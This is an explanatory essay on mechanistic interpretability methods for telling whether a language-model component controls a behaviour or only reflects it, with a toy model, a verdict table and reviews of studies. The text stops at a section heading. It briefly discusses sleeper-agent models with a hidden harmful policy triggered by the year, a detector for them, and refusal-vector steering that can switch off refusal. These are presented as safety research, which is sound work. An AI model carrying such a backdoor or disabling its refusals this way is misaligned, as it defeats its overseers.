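# Controller or readout: how to classify a model component whose causal influence is weak, asymmetric and prompt-dependent

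## What separates a component that controls a behaviour from one that only reflects it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of neural networks produce behaviour. Much of the work consists of finding a part of a model whose activity rises and falls with something the model does, such as refusing a request or switching from English to Chinese. That part may help produce the behaviour, or it may only carry a copy of information that other parts use, as a speedometer shows a car's speed without turning the wheels.

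Researchers try to tell whether a component controls a behaviour or only reflects it by changing the component and observing the behaviour. Often the behaviour changes only slightly, in only one direction, or only on some prompts. These results are hard to interpret because a weak cause could produce them, but so could an intervention that disturbed something else. There does not appear to be a single published method for deciding between these explanations, although work on interpretability and causal inference supplies most of what such a method would need.

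### Components and the residual stream

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so the vector after layer ℓ is

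h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

By the last layer, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. A final step turns it into a score for each possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with layers affecting one another by reading from it and writing to it.

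They also point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Idle information should therefore be easy to find. For example, an early layer may write a signal that the next layer uses, and the signal can then remain in the stream for the rest of the computation, where a researcher can still measure it.

Here, a component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can measure and change, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons). Directions matter because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a direction may match one concept even when no neuron does. Researchers get some directions from labelled examples and others from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that expresses a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large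 dictionary. Interpretability researchers call these entries learned features.

The meanings of "component" and "feature" vary between papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "component" mainly for neurons and attention heads. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. That definition would assume the causal role that we need to test. Below, "learned feature" means whatever the autoencoder produced, whether or not it has a causal role.

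### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe does this with one weighted sum. If such a probe can predict from the activations at layer 10 whether a film review is favourable, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. But probing does not change the model's activations, so it cannot show that any later layer uses that information. Barez and colleagues give the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later computation may never use.

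The other methods all change the model while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average, or a value from another input. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. After the sequence A B C A B, it attends to the token that followed the first B and raises the score of C. When researchers ablated such heads in small attention-only transformers, the models became worse at using earlier context to predict later tokens, which is evidence that the heads contribute to this ability. If the models had not become worse, the result would have been harder to interpret, because a model may hold the same information in several places and a duplicate could have preserved the behaviour.

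Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model reads an unfavourable review and then answers whether the critic liked the film. A researcher takes the component's value from a run on a favourable review and inserts it at the same place. If the answer moves towards yes, the component holds information about sentiment that the model uses. Barez and colleagues give a common way to score the result:

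recovery = (patched score − original score) / (score of the other run − original score)

The value is near 1 when the single component accounts for most of the difference between the two runs, and near 0 when it accounts for little.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, scaled up or down. The best-known case is the refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on prompts a model accepts from the average on prompts it refuses. Moving the activations along this vector pushed models towards refusal or away from it. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) reports a similar two-way result for a decision about a refund, where steering raised the probability of the moral choice from 71.9% to 92.0% or lowered it to 53.8%. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) calls the size of the push the "dose", a term from pharmacology, because the same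 intervention on one neuron can do nothing when small, change the behaviour at a medium size, and reduce the output to repetitive nonsense when large.

A convincing case for a component's role usually needs both observation and intervention, because they test different things. According to Barez and colleagues, a neuron that represents the colour blue should be strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it should shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. A neuron can have the expected activity without having the expected effect on output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that even a perfect match between a learned feature and a concept remains a correlational claim until someone intervenes on the feature.

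### Two positions in a causal graph

A causal graph makes the difference exact. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second with everything else held fixed. Mueller and colleagues treat a neural network's own computation as such a graph, with the input at one end, the output at the other, and the model's components as possible mediators between them. They measure a mediator's importance by its indirect effect:

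indirect effect = m(component at its natural value) − m(component set to another value)

where m is some measure of the output and the input stays the same in both terms.

In the simplest graph with both kinds of component, an input x feeds two of them:

x → c → y

x → r

The component c is in the position of a controller, on the path from the input x to the behaviour y. The component r is in the position of a readout, on a side branch that x also drives but with no arrow leading to y. Because x drives both r and y, they rise and fall together, and passive observation cannot reveal that the arrow between them is missing. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) makes the general point that a common cause can produce statistical dependence between two variables with no arrow between them. Telling a controller from a readout requires *setting* r to a value, written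 do(r) in the notation of causal inference, rather than only *seeing* r take that value.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain waves, which accompany behaviour but may not contribute to it. *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (2025) counts waves as epiphenomenal, or causally idle, if forcing them to a value leaves the distribution of behaviour unchanged once the other chosen predictors are known. It also argues that waves would still be a cause of behaviour if they influenced it only through the firing of neurons. Similarly, an early component in a transformer can be a controller even if it affects the output only through the later layers that read what it wrote.

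Position alone is not enough to classify a component, however, because few components have an effect of exactly zero. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it, dividing by a quantity that depends on the whole vector, so a change to almost any component slightly rescales the contribution of every other. Janzing and colleagues observe that anyone drawing a causal graph has to decide how detailed it should be, which requires a way to tell weak arrows from strong ones. The working definitions therefore include effect size. A component is a controller if changing its value reliably moves the behaviour in both directions, by a large share of the behaviour's natural variation, across the prompts in scope. It is a readout if it carries information about the behaviour but changing it has no meaningful effect on that behaviour. Components that fit neither definition need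 intermediate verdicts.

"Controller" and "readout" already have other uses. Interpretability papers often call the researcher's own instrument a readout. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) contrasts "probe readouts" with "behavioral drivers", *Representation Without Control* (2026) contrasts activation readout with steering, and *ObserverBench* (2026) uses the term "fitted readout". In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), a quantitative readout is the measure of an experiment's outcome. Liu uses "readout axis" for the direction that downstream computation immediately responds to, and "controller" for a neuron that causally controls a behaviour, which is close to the meaning here. In *ObserverBench*, a controller is a procedure that chooses interventions. From here on, both words refer only to parts of the model. The researcher's instruments are called probes or lenses,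 and the behavioural measure used to score an experiment's effect is called the endpoint.

### A toy model of an ambiguous component

A small example shows how a component can be hard to classify even when every equation is known. A model has to answer yes or no, and its input contains one relevant fact, x, which is 1 or 0. Two components copy that fact, so c = x and r = x. The endpoint y is the log-odds of yes, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. At y = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at y = 2 the probability of yes is about 88%. The rest of the model computes

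y = 4c − 2 + 0.4·z·max(0, r)

where z is 1 on some prompts and 0 on others, depending on some further aspect of the wording. The expression max(0, r) equals r when r is positive and zero otherwise. Many neural networks contain this kind of one-sided function, under the name ReLU.

A probe on either component recovers x perfectly. Interventions give very different results, as the changes in y for an input with x = 1 show:

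| Intervention at x = 1 | Change in y when z = 1 | Change in y when z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Push c up by 2 | +8 | +8 |
| Push c down by 2 | −8 | −8 |
| Push r up by 2 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Push r down by 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The component c meets every part of the definition of a controller. The effect of r is weak, asymmetric and prompt-dependent, and each property comes from a different part of the equation. The effect is weak because the coefficient on r's term is 0.4, while the coefficient on c is 4. It is asymmetric because max(0, r) rises by 2 when r is pushed up from 1 to 3, but falls by only 1 when r is pushed down from 1 to −1. It depends on the prompt because z switches the whole term on or off.

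Recording only r and y doesn't reveal how much r affects y. On prompts with z = 1, changing the input from x = 0 to x = 1 raises r by 1 and y by 4.4, from −2 to 2.4. Setting r from 0 to 1 while holding c fixed raises y by only 0.4. The other 4 comes from c, and r appears to cause it only because r and c always change together. Patching gives the same split. Copying r from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 recovers 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, of the difference in y between the runs, and copying c recovers the other 91%.

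The measured effect also depends on the starting value of r. With x = 0 and z = 1, r begins at zero. An upward push of 2 still adds 0.8, but a downward push now does nothing because max(0, r) is already 0. A researcher who tried only downward pushes on such inputs would conclude that r has no influence. Something similar happened in the experiments of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, which used a small artificial network whose output passes through a ReLU. In one check, the code steered a feature with the wrong sign, the ReLU clipped the result, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0, although steering the feature in the right direction did have an effect.

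Averages can also hide how an effect varies between prompts. If half of the prompts have z = 1, pushing r up by 2 raises y by 0.4 on average, but no individual prompt shows a rise of 0.4. Janzing and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Y equals 1 when exactly one of two binary variables, X and Z, equals 1. Changing X while holding Z fixed then always flips Y. But if Z is independent of X and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the flips cancel and the average effect of X is zero.

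Whether r is only a readout depends on the prompt. It is strictly a readout when z = 0, because it has no arrow to y, but when z = 1 it lies on a real, though minor, path to the output. Both facts are clear to someone who knows the equation, but a researcher working on an actual language model has only noisy measurements and does not know that z exists.

### What depends on the verdict

The label matters because people want components for different purposes, and a component can be excellent for one and useless for another.

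A monitor needs a component that tracks the behaviour, and whether that component causes anything is secondary. Barez and colleagues cite a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follow a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. The detector is a single direction, the difference between the average activations when the assistant answers yes and when it answers no to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would separate them. The detector's accuracy is therefore almost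 no evidence that this direction drives the harmful policy, though it is good evidence that the detector works.

In the toy model, r is as good a monitor as c while the model runs normally. But if we set c to 0 on an input with x = 1, the log-odds drop to −1.6 or −2 and the answer becomes no, while r stays at 1 and a monitor based on it still reports yes. A monitor built on a readout depends on the link between the common cause and the behaviour, and intervening on the controller breaks that link.

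An intervention needs a component that changes the behaviour, which a readout does not do, however well a probe can decode it. Liu points out that a single neuron able to switch off refusal is a security hole, and that a neuron's inability to do so is a form of robustness. A developer who mistook a readout for a controller would guard or edit the wrong part of the model. Even intervening on a correctly identified controller may work poorly. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) tested interventions based on sparse autoencoders, probes and two kinds of lens, and found that they often made the model's text less coherent and did worse than changing the prompt.

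An explanation needs a component that the model uses. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request, which it may have done because it represented the request as toxic or because the request mentioned a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. A probe might find toxicity in the activations either way. If that representation is only a readout and the mention of the group caused the refusal, "it refused because the request was toxic" is a false explanation, and the model will probably wrongly refuse harmless requests that mention the same group. Weak components matter more for explanation than for intervention. An explanation of the toy model that leaves out r would be exactly right on inputs with z = 0 but off by 0.4 on inputs with x = 1 and z = 1.

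## Setting out the possible verdicts and what each predicts

Two researchers could measure the toy component r without error and still disagree about its label. On prompts with z = 1, r accounts for about 9% of the natural difference in the log-odds. A researcher who ignores anything below 20% would call r a readout, while one who counts anything above 5% would call it a partial controller. A partial controller has a real, specific effect that is small, mainly one-directional or confined to some prompts. Either cut-off could be reasonable, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the 9% can pick the one that gives the more interesting verdict.

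### What a claim of control has to state

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that words such as "mechanism" and "feature" mean different things in different papers because researchers often don't state what quantity they are estimating. They use the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer the research question if one could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is decodability, or how well a classifier can recover a variable from activations. An intervention's estimand is the change in some output measure when the experimenter alters the activation. A claim about that change must also name an intervention class, the set of manipulations it covers, because zeroing a direction may have an effect when doubling it does not, or vice versa.

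To show which evidence supports which claim, they use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions into three levels. Take refusal as the behaviour y and some activation as h. The lowest level is association, where the question is whether h predicts refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not follow that the layer computes refusal. The middle level is intervention, which compares the refusal rate after setting the activation to a chosen value h′ with the ordinary rate:

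p(y | do(h = h′)) ≠ p(y)

A difference shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal). The top level is counterfactual. It concerns what change to h would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded.

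Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at the next, because different causal structures can produce the same data. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. For a successful probe, the class includes models that use the information and models that do not, and more labelled data would not separate them. Decodability is an association, so it cannot justify a claim of control.

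Several explanations can fit the same intervention result. If patching a component changes the behaviour, other components may be able to produce the same effect, so the result does not show that the behaviour depends on this one. Joshi and colleagues therefore count even "controls" as a top-level claim that steering alone does not support. Here, "controller" means only that a component has an average effect under stated interventions and over stated prompts, and other components may have the same effect.

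Overstatement seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of the method behind it. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the claims they could score, typically where a paper described patching results with a verb such as "encodes". The figure is rough because language models did the annotation with some human checking, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% when several models repeated it. It also measures only wording, so a claim with an overstated verb may still be true.

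Some researchers see less need for causal language. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) hold that researchers should pick measurable tasks that stand in for their real goals and judge methods by success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success carries over to the real goals only if the evidence has ruled out explanations that would work on the stand-in task and fail elsewhere. The reply seems strongest for control, because someone who wants only a monitor is making an associational claim and can check it on new data.

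### Choices to make before the intervention

For a single component, the researcher has to specify in advance the component and its site, the variable it supposedly carries, the endpoint, the prompts in scope, the interventions, and the smallest effect that would matter. In the film-review example, the component might be one direction at layer 10, at the last token, and the variable might be whether the review is favourable. The endpoint could be the log-odds of "yes", and the prompts could be English reviews of ordinary length. The researcher might plan to test both removing and adding the direction, and to disregard any effect smaller than a tenth of the natural difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews.

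The site matters because the same kind of direction can seem to have a strong effect in one layer and little in another. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies the direction that separates English from Chinese output in the model Qwen 3.5-2B. It reports that ablating this direction in early and middle layers left the Chinese share of the output at 0.890, while ablating it at layer 24, the last, cut the share to 0.176. Trying every layer and reporting only the last would present a search as a test. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, avoids this by choosing the site on separate development data, according to what the activations represent there, and fixing it before looking at any intervention result.

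The variable needs similar care, because a probe that appears to have found the model's final decision may have found only the candidate answer the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that just before a model names a candidate answer in its written reasoning, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name.

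An intervention can change a model's next-token probabilities without changing the text it writes, so the two endpoints differ in sensitivity. Eftekharizadeh used both to test whether models reuse the cause of an answer when they later explain that answer. The cause was a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, although their explanations almost never mentioned it. If a model always writes its most probable token, an intervention that never changes which token is most probable has exactly zero effect on the text, even if it changes the probabilities. Eftekharizadeh therefore fixes the order in which to read the two endpoints and does not let success on one make up for failure on the other.

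The smallest effect that matters determines how much data the researcher needs. "No meaningful effect" is a justified conclusion only when the whole range of plausible values lies below that cut-off, which is rare in a small experiment. Han and colleagues therefore required at least 150 items for a verdict. One of their tests had only 61, so they classed it as "underpowered", although its estimate was 0.157 with an interval from 0.009 to 0.305, which many papers would report as a positive finding. They call their rules "pre-specified" instead of "preregistered" because the time-stamped record is not public, so outsiders cannot check when the rules were written.

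### The table of verdicts

The table below combines tests that are common separately, but no single published source contains the whole table. For instance, *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of learned features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in the weaker language, necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in the stronger one, and specific if matched random features do not have the same effect. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) also treats the effects of adding and removing a direction as separate causal properties.

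Joint removal means ablating the component together with others that carry the same variable. Opposing prompts are pairs in which the variable takes opposite values, so a researcher can insert each prompt's value into the other. A matched control is the same intervention applied at the same strength to a random or irrelevant component.

| Verdict | Decoding | Removal | Addition | Joint removal | Opposing prompts | Matched controls |
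|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Usually succeeds | Large effect | Large effect the other way | Effect already large without the others | Behaviour follows the inserted value both ways | Much weaker than the component |
| Partial controller: one-directional | Succeeds | Clear effect, if addition has little | Clear effect, if removal has little | Missing direction stays missing | Behaviour follows the inserted value one way only | Weaker in the working direction |
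| Partial controller: prompt-dependent | Succeeds | Effect on some prompts | Effect on some prompts | Effect stays confined to those prompts | Works on some kinds of pair, and again on new pairs of those kinds | Weaker on those prompts |
| Partial controller: redundant | Succeeds | Little effect | Often a clear effect | Much more than the separate removals added together | Inserting the group's values works better than inserting one | Removing a random group does much less |
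| Readout | Succeeds | No meaningful effect | No meaningful effect | Including it makes no difference | Behaviour stays the same | About as weak as the component |
| Undetermined | Any result | Could be zero or meaningful | Could be zero or meaningful | Missing or unclear | Differences could be noise | Missing, or as strong as the component |

The partial verdicts can overlap. The toy component r, for example, is both prompt-dependent and stronger in one direction. A component with a small effect in both directions on every prompt also counts as a partial controller if that effect exceeds both the cut-off and the effects of the matched controls.

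The decoding entry is nearly the same in every row, so decoding can rule a candidate out but cannot distinguish between the verdicts. Removing a component on its own cannot distinguish a readout from a redundant component, but joint removal can. A strong effect from addition doesn't prove that the model normally uses the component. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* cites earlier work in which patching changed the output by activating a pathway that is dormant in the unmodified model.

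The language axis comes close to the controller row. At layer 18, steering towards Chinese produced a Chinese share of 0.994, against 0.027 for random directions of equal length. Steering the other way lowered the share to 0.001, while the random directions left it at 0.866. For the readout row, *Representation Without Control* describes a direction at layer 18 of the model Gemma that indicates whether an earlier gain or loss has been realised or exists only on paper. A probe could read this from prompts not used to build the direction, but moving the activations along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. This result matches the readout prediction for addition but does not settle what joint removal would do.

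A random direction can be too weak a control. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, a direction fitted to the expert's suggested option had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry in all three repetitions. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure, so that it carried no information about which option the expert had named. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the variable's apparent effect came from the fitting procedure and the place of the intervention. When a direction fails this control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that causal use is "not established", because the model might use the variable through a route the experiment did not test. This verdict corresponds to "undetermined" in the table.

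### A test with thresholds fixed in advance

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) quantifies several of these predictions before testing them. It studies questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk", even though the car has to be there too.

They wrote 100 scenarios in four versions. In the first, the constraint applies but isn't mentioned. The second removes the constraint, and the third states it explicitly. The fourth replaces that statement with a neutral sentence of similar length, to check whether any extra text would help. Across 14 models, testing without the constraint revealed a problem that the first version did not. Llama-4 answered 79.2% of questions correctly where the constraint applied but only 50.5% where it did not, because it often gave the cautious answer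 in both cases. Four prompting strategies, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, raised average accuracy by 1 to 4 points where the constraint applied and lowered it by roughly 40 points where it did not. If they had tested only the first version, these strategies would have looked like modest improvements.

Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B to tell prompts with the constraint from prompts without it, and picked the layer where the probe did best. They then copied the whole activation vector at the last token from the version that states the constraint into each of the first two versions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting wrong one, in nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

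| Test | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Gap in probe accuracy between prompts with and without the constraint | Within 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Correlation between probe value and decision | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Effect of patching where the constraint applies | More than 1.0 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Effect of patching where they removed it | No more than 1.0 nat either way | −0.84 | +0.03 |

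Both models passed the probe tests, and both failed the correlation test at the chosen layer. Only Qwen3-14B passed the patching test, where the shift of 6.38 nats multiplied the ratio in favour of the correct answer by almost 600. A researcher who stopped after the correlation test would have given both models the same label. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B holds the information but does not use it in the decision.

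The thresholds make these results easy to check, but the verdicts are less certain than the paper's title suggests. For Qwen3-14B, the patch replaced the entire activation vector, so the effect may come from something other than the direction the probe found. Li and colleagues mention a control that shuffles the donor prompts but give no result for it. The limit of 1.0 nat on prompts without the constraint also suits a repair better than a test of control, because inserting a vector that carried "the constraint applies" and controlled the decision should have pushed the model strongly towards the wrong answer on those prompts. The actual change, −0.84 nats, was in that direction but small, which fits a prompt-dependent partial controller better than a full one. It is also not safely within the limit. Li and colleagues put the typical variation at about 3 nats, and if single scenarios vary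 that much, the average over 100 has a standard error of about 0.3.

The near-zero effect in GPT-OSS-20B comes from patching one layer at one token position. Attention heads in later layers could still collect information from the earlier tokens, which the patch left unchanged, and Li and colleagues accept that patching several layers might succeed where patching one failed. They also do not report the endpoint on unpatched prompts that state the constraint, so we cannot tell how large a shift a fully successful patch would have produced. Without joint removal or a patch across several layers, the result fits both a readout and a redundant partial controller, so the table's verdict is "undetermined".

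## Testing whether the component carries the information, and what that leaves open

In the car-wash experiment, linear probes distinguished prompts with the unstated constraint from prompts without it at least 88% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how the same probes would score on activations that held no information about the constraint. A probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred examples can memorise its training data. It may also generalise well by picking up something that correlates with the constraint, such as the topic or length of the prompt.

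### What a fair test of decodability needs

A probe should be tested on prompts it has not seen, and a random split often fails to ensure this. If versions of the same passage appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can succeed by recognising the passage. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) kept all versions of a passage on the same side of the split and trained one linear probe to identify which of twenty languages a passage was in. The probe's accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 80.8%, depending on what the prompt asked the model to do.

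A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best will beat the 5% expected from guessing, even if the probes have learned only noise. Mazaheri therefore measured a floor by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which gave 9.0%. The real probe scored 6.4 to 9.0 times this floor, compared with 12 to 16 times the 5% from guessing.

A shuffled-label control cannot show whether a probe relies on the information of interest or on something else that correlates with the labels, because shuffling removes both correlations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts in which the system message, normally written by a developer, conflicts with the user's request. Probes were trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to predict which side the model would follow. The best probe reached 97% accuracy,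 against about 50% with shuffled labels. But a classifier given only the constraint in dispute and how each side had phrased it, with no activations, reached 80%, because the model follows the system message much more often on some constraints than on others. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points over this baseline.

When researchers know which confound might inflate a probe's score, they can shuffle the labels separately within each value of that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed in a patching test. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling labels only among activations at the same position preserves the link between position and success, so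 the shuffled-label baseline also benefits from it. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this baseline, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

A stricter test edits the input so that only the variable changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses the term "weak decodability" for success on new examples of the same kind as the training data. "Strong decodability" requires the same probe, without retraining, to give the correct new value after such an edit. In the film-review example, replacing "delightful" with "dreadful" should flip the probe's output, and replacing the film's title should not. Mazaheri used parallel translations, so he could change a passage's language and keep its content. He also included the names of the candidate languages in every version of the prompt. When he deliberately included them in only some versions, his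 main effect grew by 26%.

The test prompts also have to resemble those on which the behaviour occurs. *Representation Without Control*, the study of realised and paper gains, built its direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts. On another 756 pairs, in which the behaviour of interest never arises, the direction ranked the two prompts correctly 91.1% of the time. On the 324 pairs that asked the model for a risky choice, accuracy fell to 80.6% and the average gap between the two prompts shrank by two-thirds.

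### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones, and that it is less clear how to design a control task for properties of whole sentences.

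*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why the subtraction matters. Nadaf trained nonlinear probes to name an object's typical colour, and the correct colour was among their ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time in six models. Control probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%, because there are so few common colours that a probe can score well while ignoring the object.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained a linear probe and deleted the direction it found, until no linear probe could recover the property. They then checked whether the model's performance suffered. But deleting many directions can itself do damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, deleting random directions harmed performance more than the original method did. This did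 not happen with two methods that remove information more precisely.

### Why the best probe can point the wrong way

Researchers who have a sound probe often use its direction for steering too. This can fail even if the model uses the variable.

Suppose the activations fall into two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Let Δμ be the difference between the class averages, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly the coordinates vary together. If both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ, the linear probe that separates them best is the linear discriminant

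w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

The classes differ on average along Δμ, but the probe measures along w. These are the same direction only in special cases, for instance when all coordinates vary equally and independently. A case with two coordinates shows how they separate:

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], Δμ = (1, 0)

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

w = (1/0.19, −0.9/0.19) ≈ (5.3, −4.7)

The angle between w and Δμ is about 42 degrees (its tangent is 0.9). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but the probe gives it almost as much weight as the first because the two coordinates share most of their noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the gap between the classes at 1 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19.

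Cancelling noise does not help steering. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a push along Δμ affects them more than an equally long push along w. A push of length 1 along Δμ raises that coordinate by 1, while one along w raises it by only 0.74 and lowers the second coordinate by 0.67. The two coordinates normally rise and fall together, so the push along w also produces a combination that rarely occurs in the model.

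Directions between these extremes come from adding a multiple of the identity matrix I before inverting:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

At λ = 0 this is the discriminant, and as λ grows it turns towards Δμ. In the example, the trade-off looks like this:

| Direction | Angle from Δμ | AUROC as a probe | Change in first coordinate from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant (λ = 0) | 42° | 0.95 | 0.74 |
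| Intermediate (λ = 1) | 24° | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mean difference | 0° | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The last column depends on the assumption that later layers respond only to the first coordinate. If they instead computed the weighted sum w·h from the activation h, a push along w would change that sum more than any other push of the same length, and the best probe would also be the best steering direction. We cannot tell from activation statistics which is true of a given model.

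*Decodability is Not Causality* makes the same point about learned features. It decomposes a probe for true statements into sparse autoencoder features and ablates different groups of them. Ablating features chosen partly by their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times the rate for the features that best matched the probe's direction.

### How the two directions compare in language models

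Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured probing and steering along the whole family w_λ. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that all directions changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

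Probing worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance of a coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times as large as the best value for probing, which gave directions much closer to the mean difference. Across ten depths in each model, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

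The loss of steering effect from using the best probe varied. For truthfulness, the probe direction moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference (Δμ) did. Sadeghi and Becker explain this by predicting that only the part of a push along Δμ affects the behaviour. The cosine between the probe and Δμ was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed only a 1.3 to 1.5 times larger push to compensate. The prediction correctly located the best steering directions in all six combinations of model and concept.

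For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better than either might suggest. Much of that advantage seems to have come from using full reviews for probing and shortened ones for steering, since it disappeared in two of the three models when both used the same texts. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction near the best probe steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference once the texts matched, mainly because the mean difference lost two-thirds of its effect. The evidence that probing and steering peak at different places is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one steering method.

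Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a larger gap in their study of conflicting instructions. They derived directions using the mean difference, the discriminant and logistic regression (a standard linear classifier). At their best layers, these predicted the winning side with accuracies of 81%, 97% and 92%, respectively. The directions were only weakly aligned, with average cosines between 0.02 and 0.30.

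They then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system message in four kinds of conflict, such as a demand for JSON against a demand for plain prose. Without steering, it did so in 0.132 of coherent responses. The discriminant separated the two outcomes best at the layer they steered, but steering with it raised the rate only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic-regression probes, one per conflict, gave the highest rate, 0.530. At a slightly lower strength, the average reached 0.395, while the individual probes reached only 0.11 to 0.26.

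This result shows that ranking candidates by accuracy can put a poor steering direction first. The successful direction was an average of probes, so the result does not show that the mean difference steers best. It also covers only one model and the same four conflicts that supplied the probes, so it may not hold for other models or conflicts.

A probe may be able to steer well while keeping most of its accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts its probes to directions with a large capacity to affect later computation. These probes steered much better than ordinary ones, particularly in early and middle layers, and their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A weak steering result from an unrestricted probe is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the variable. Before calling a component a readout, a researcher should at least try steering with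 the mean difference.

### Equal lens readings with unequal effects

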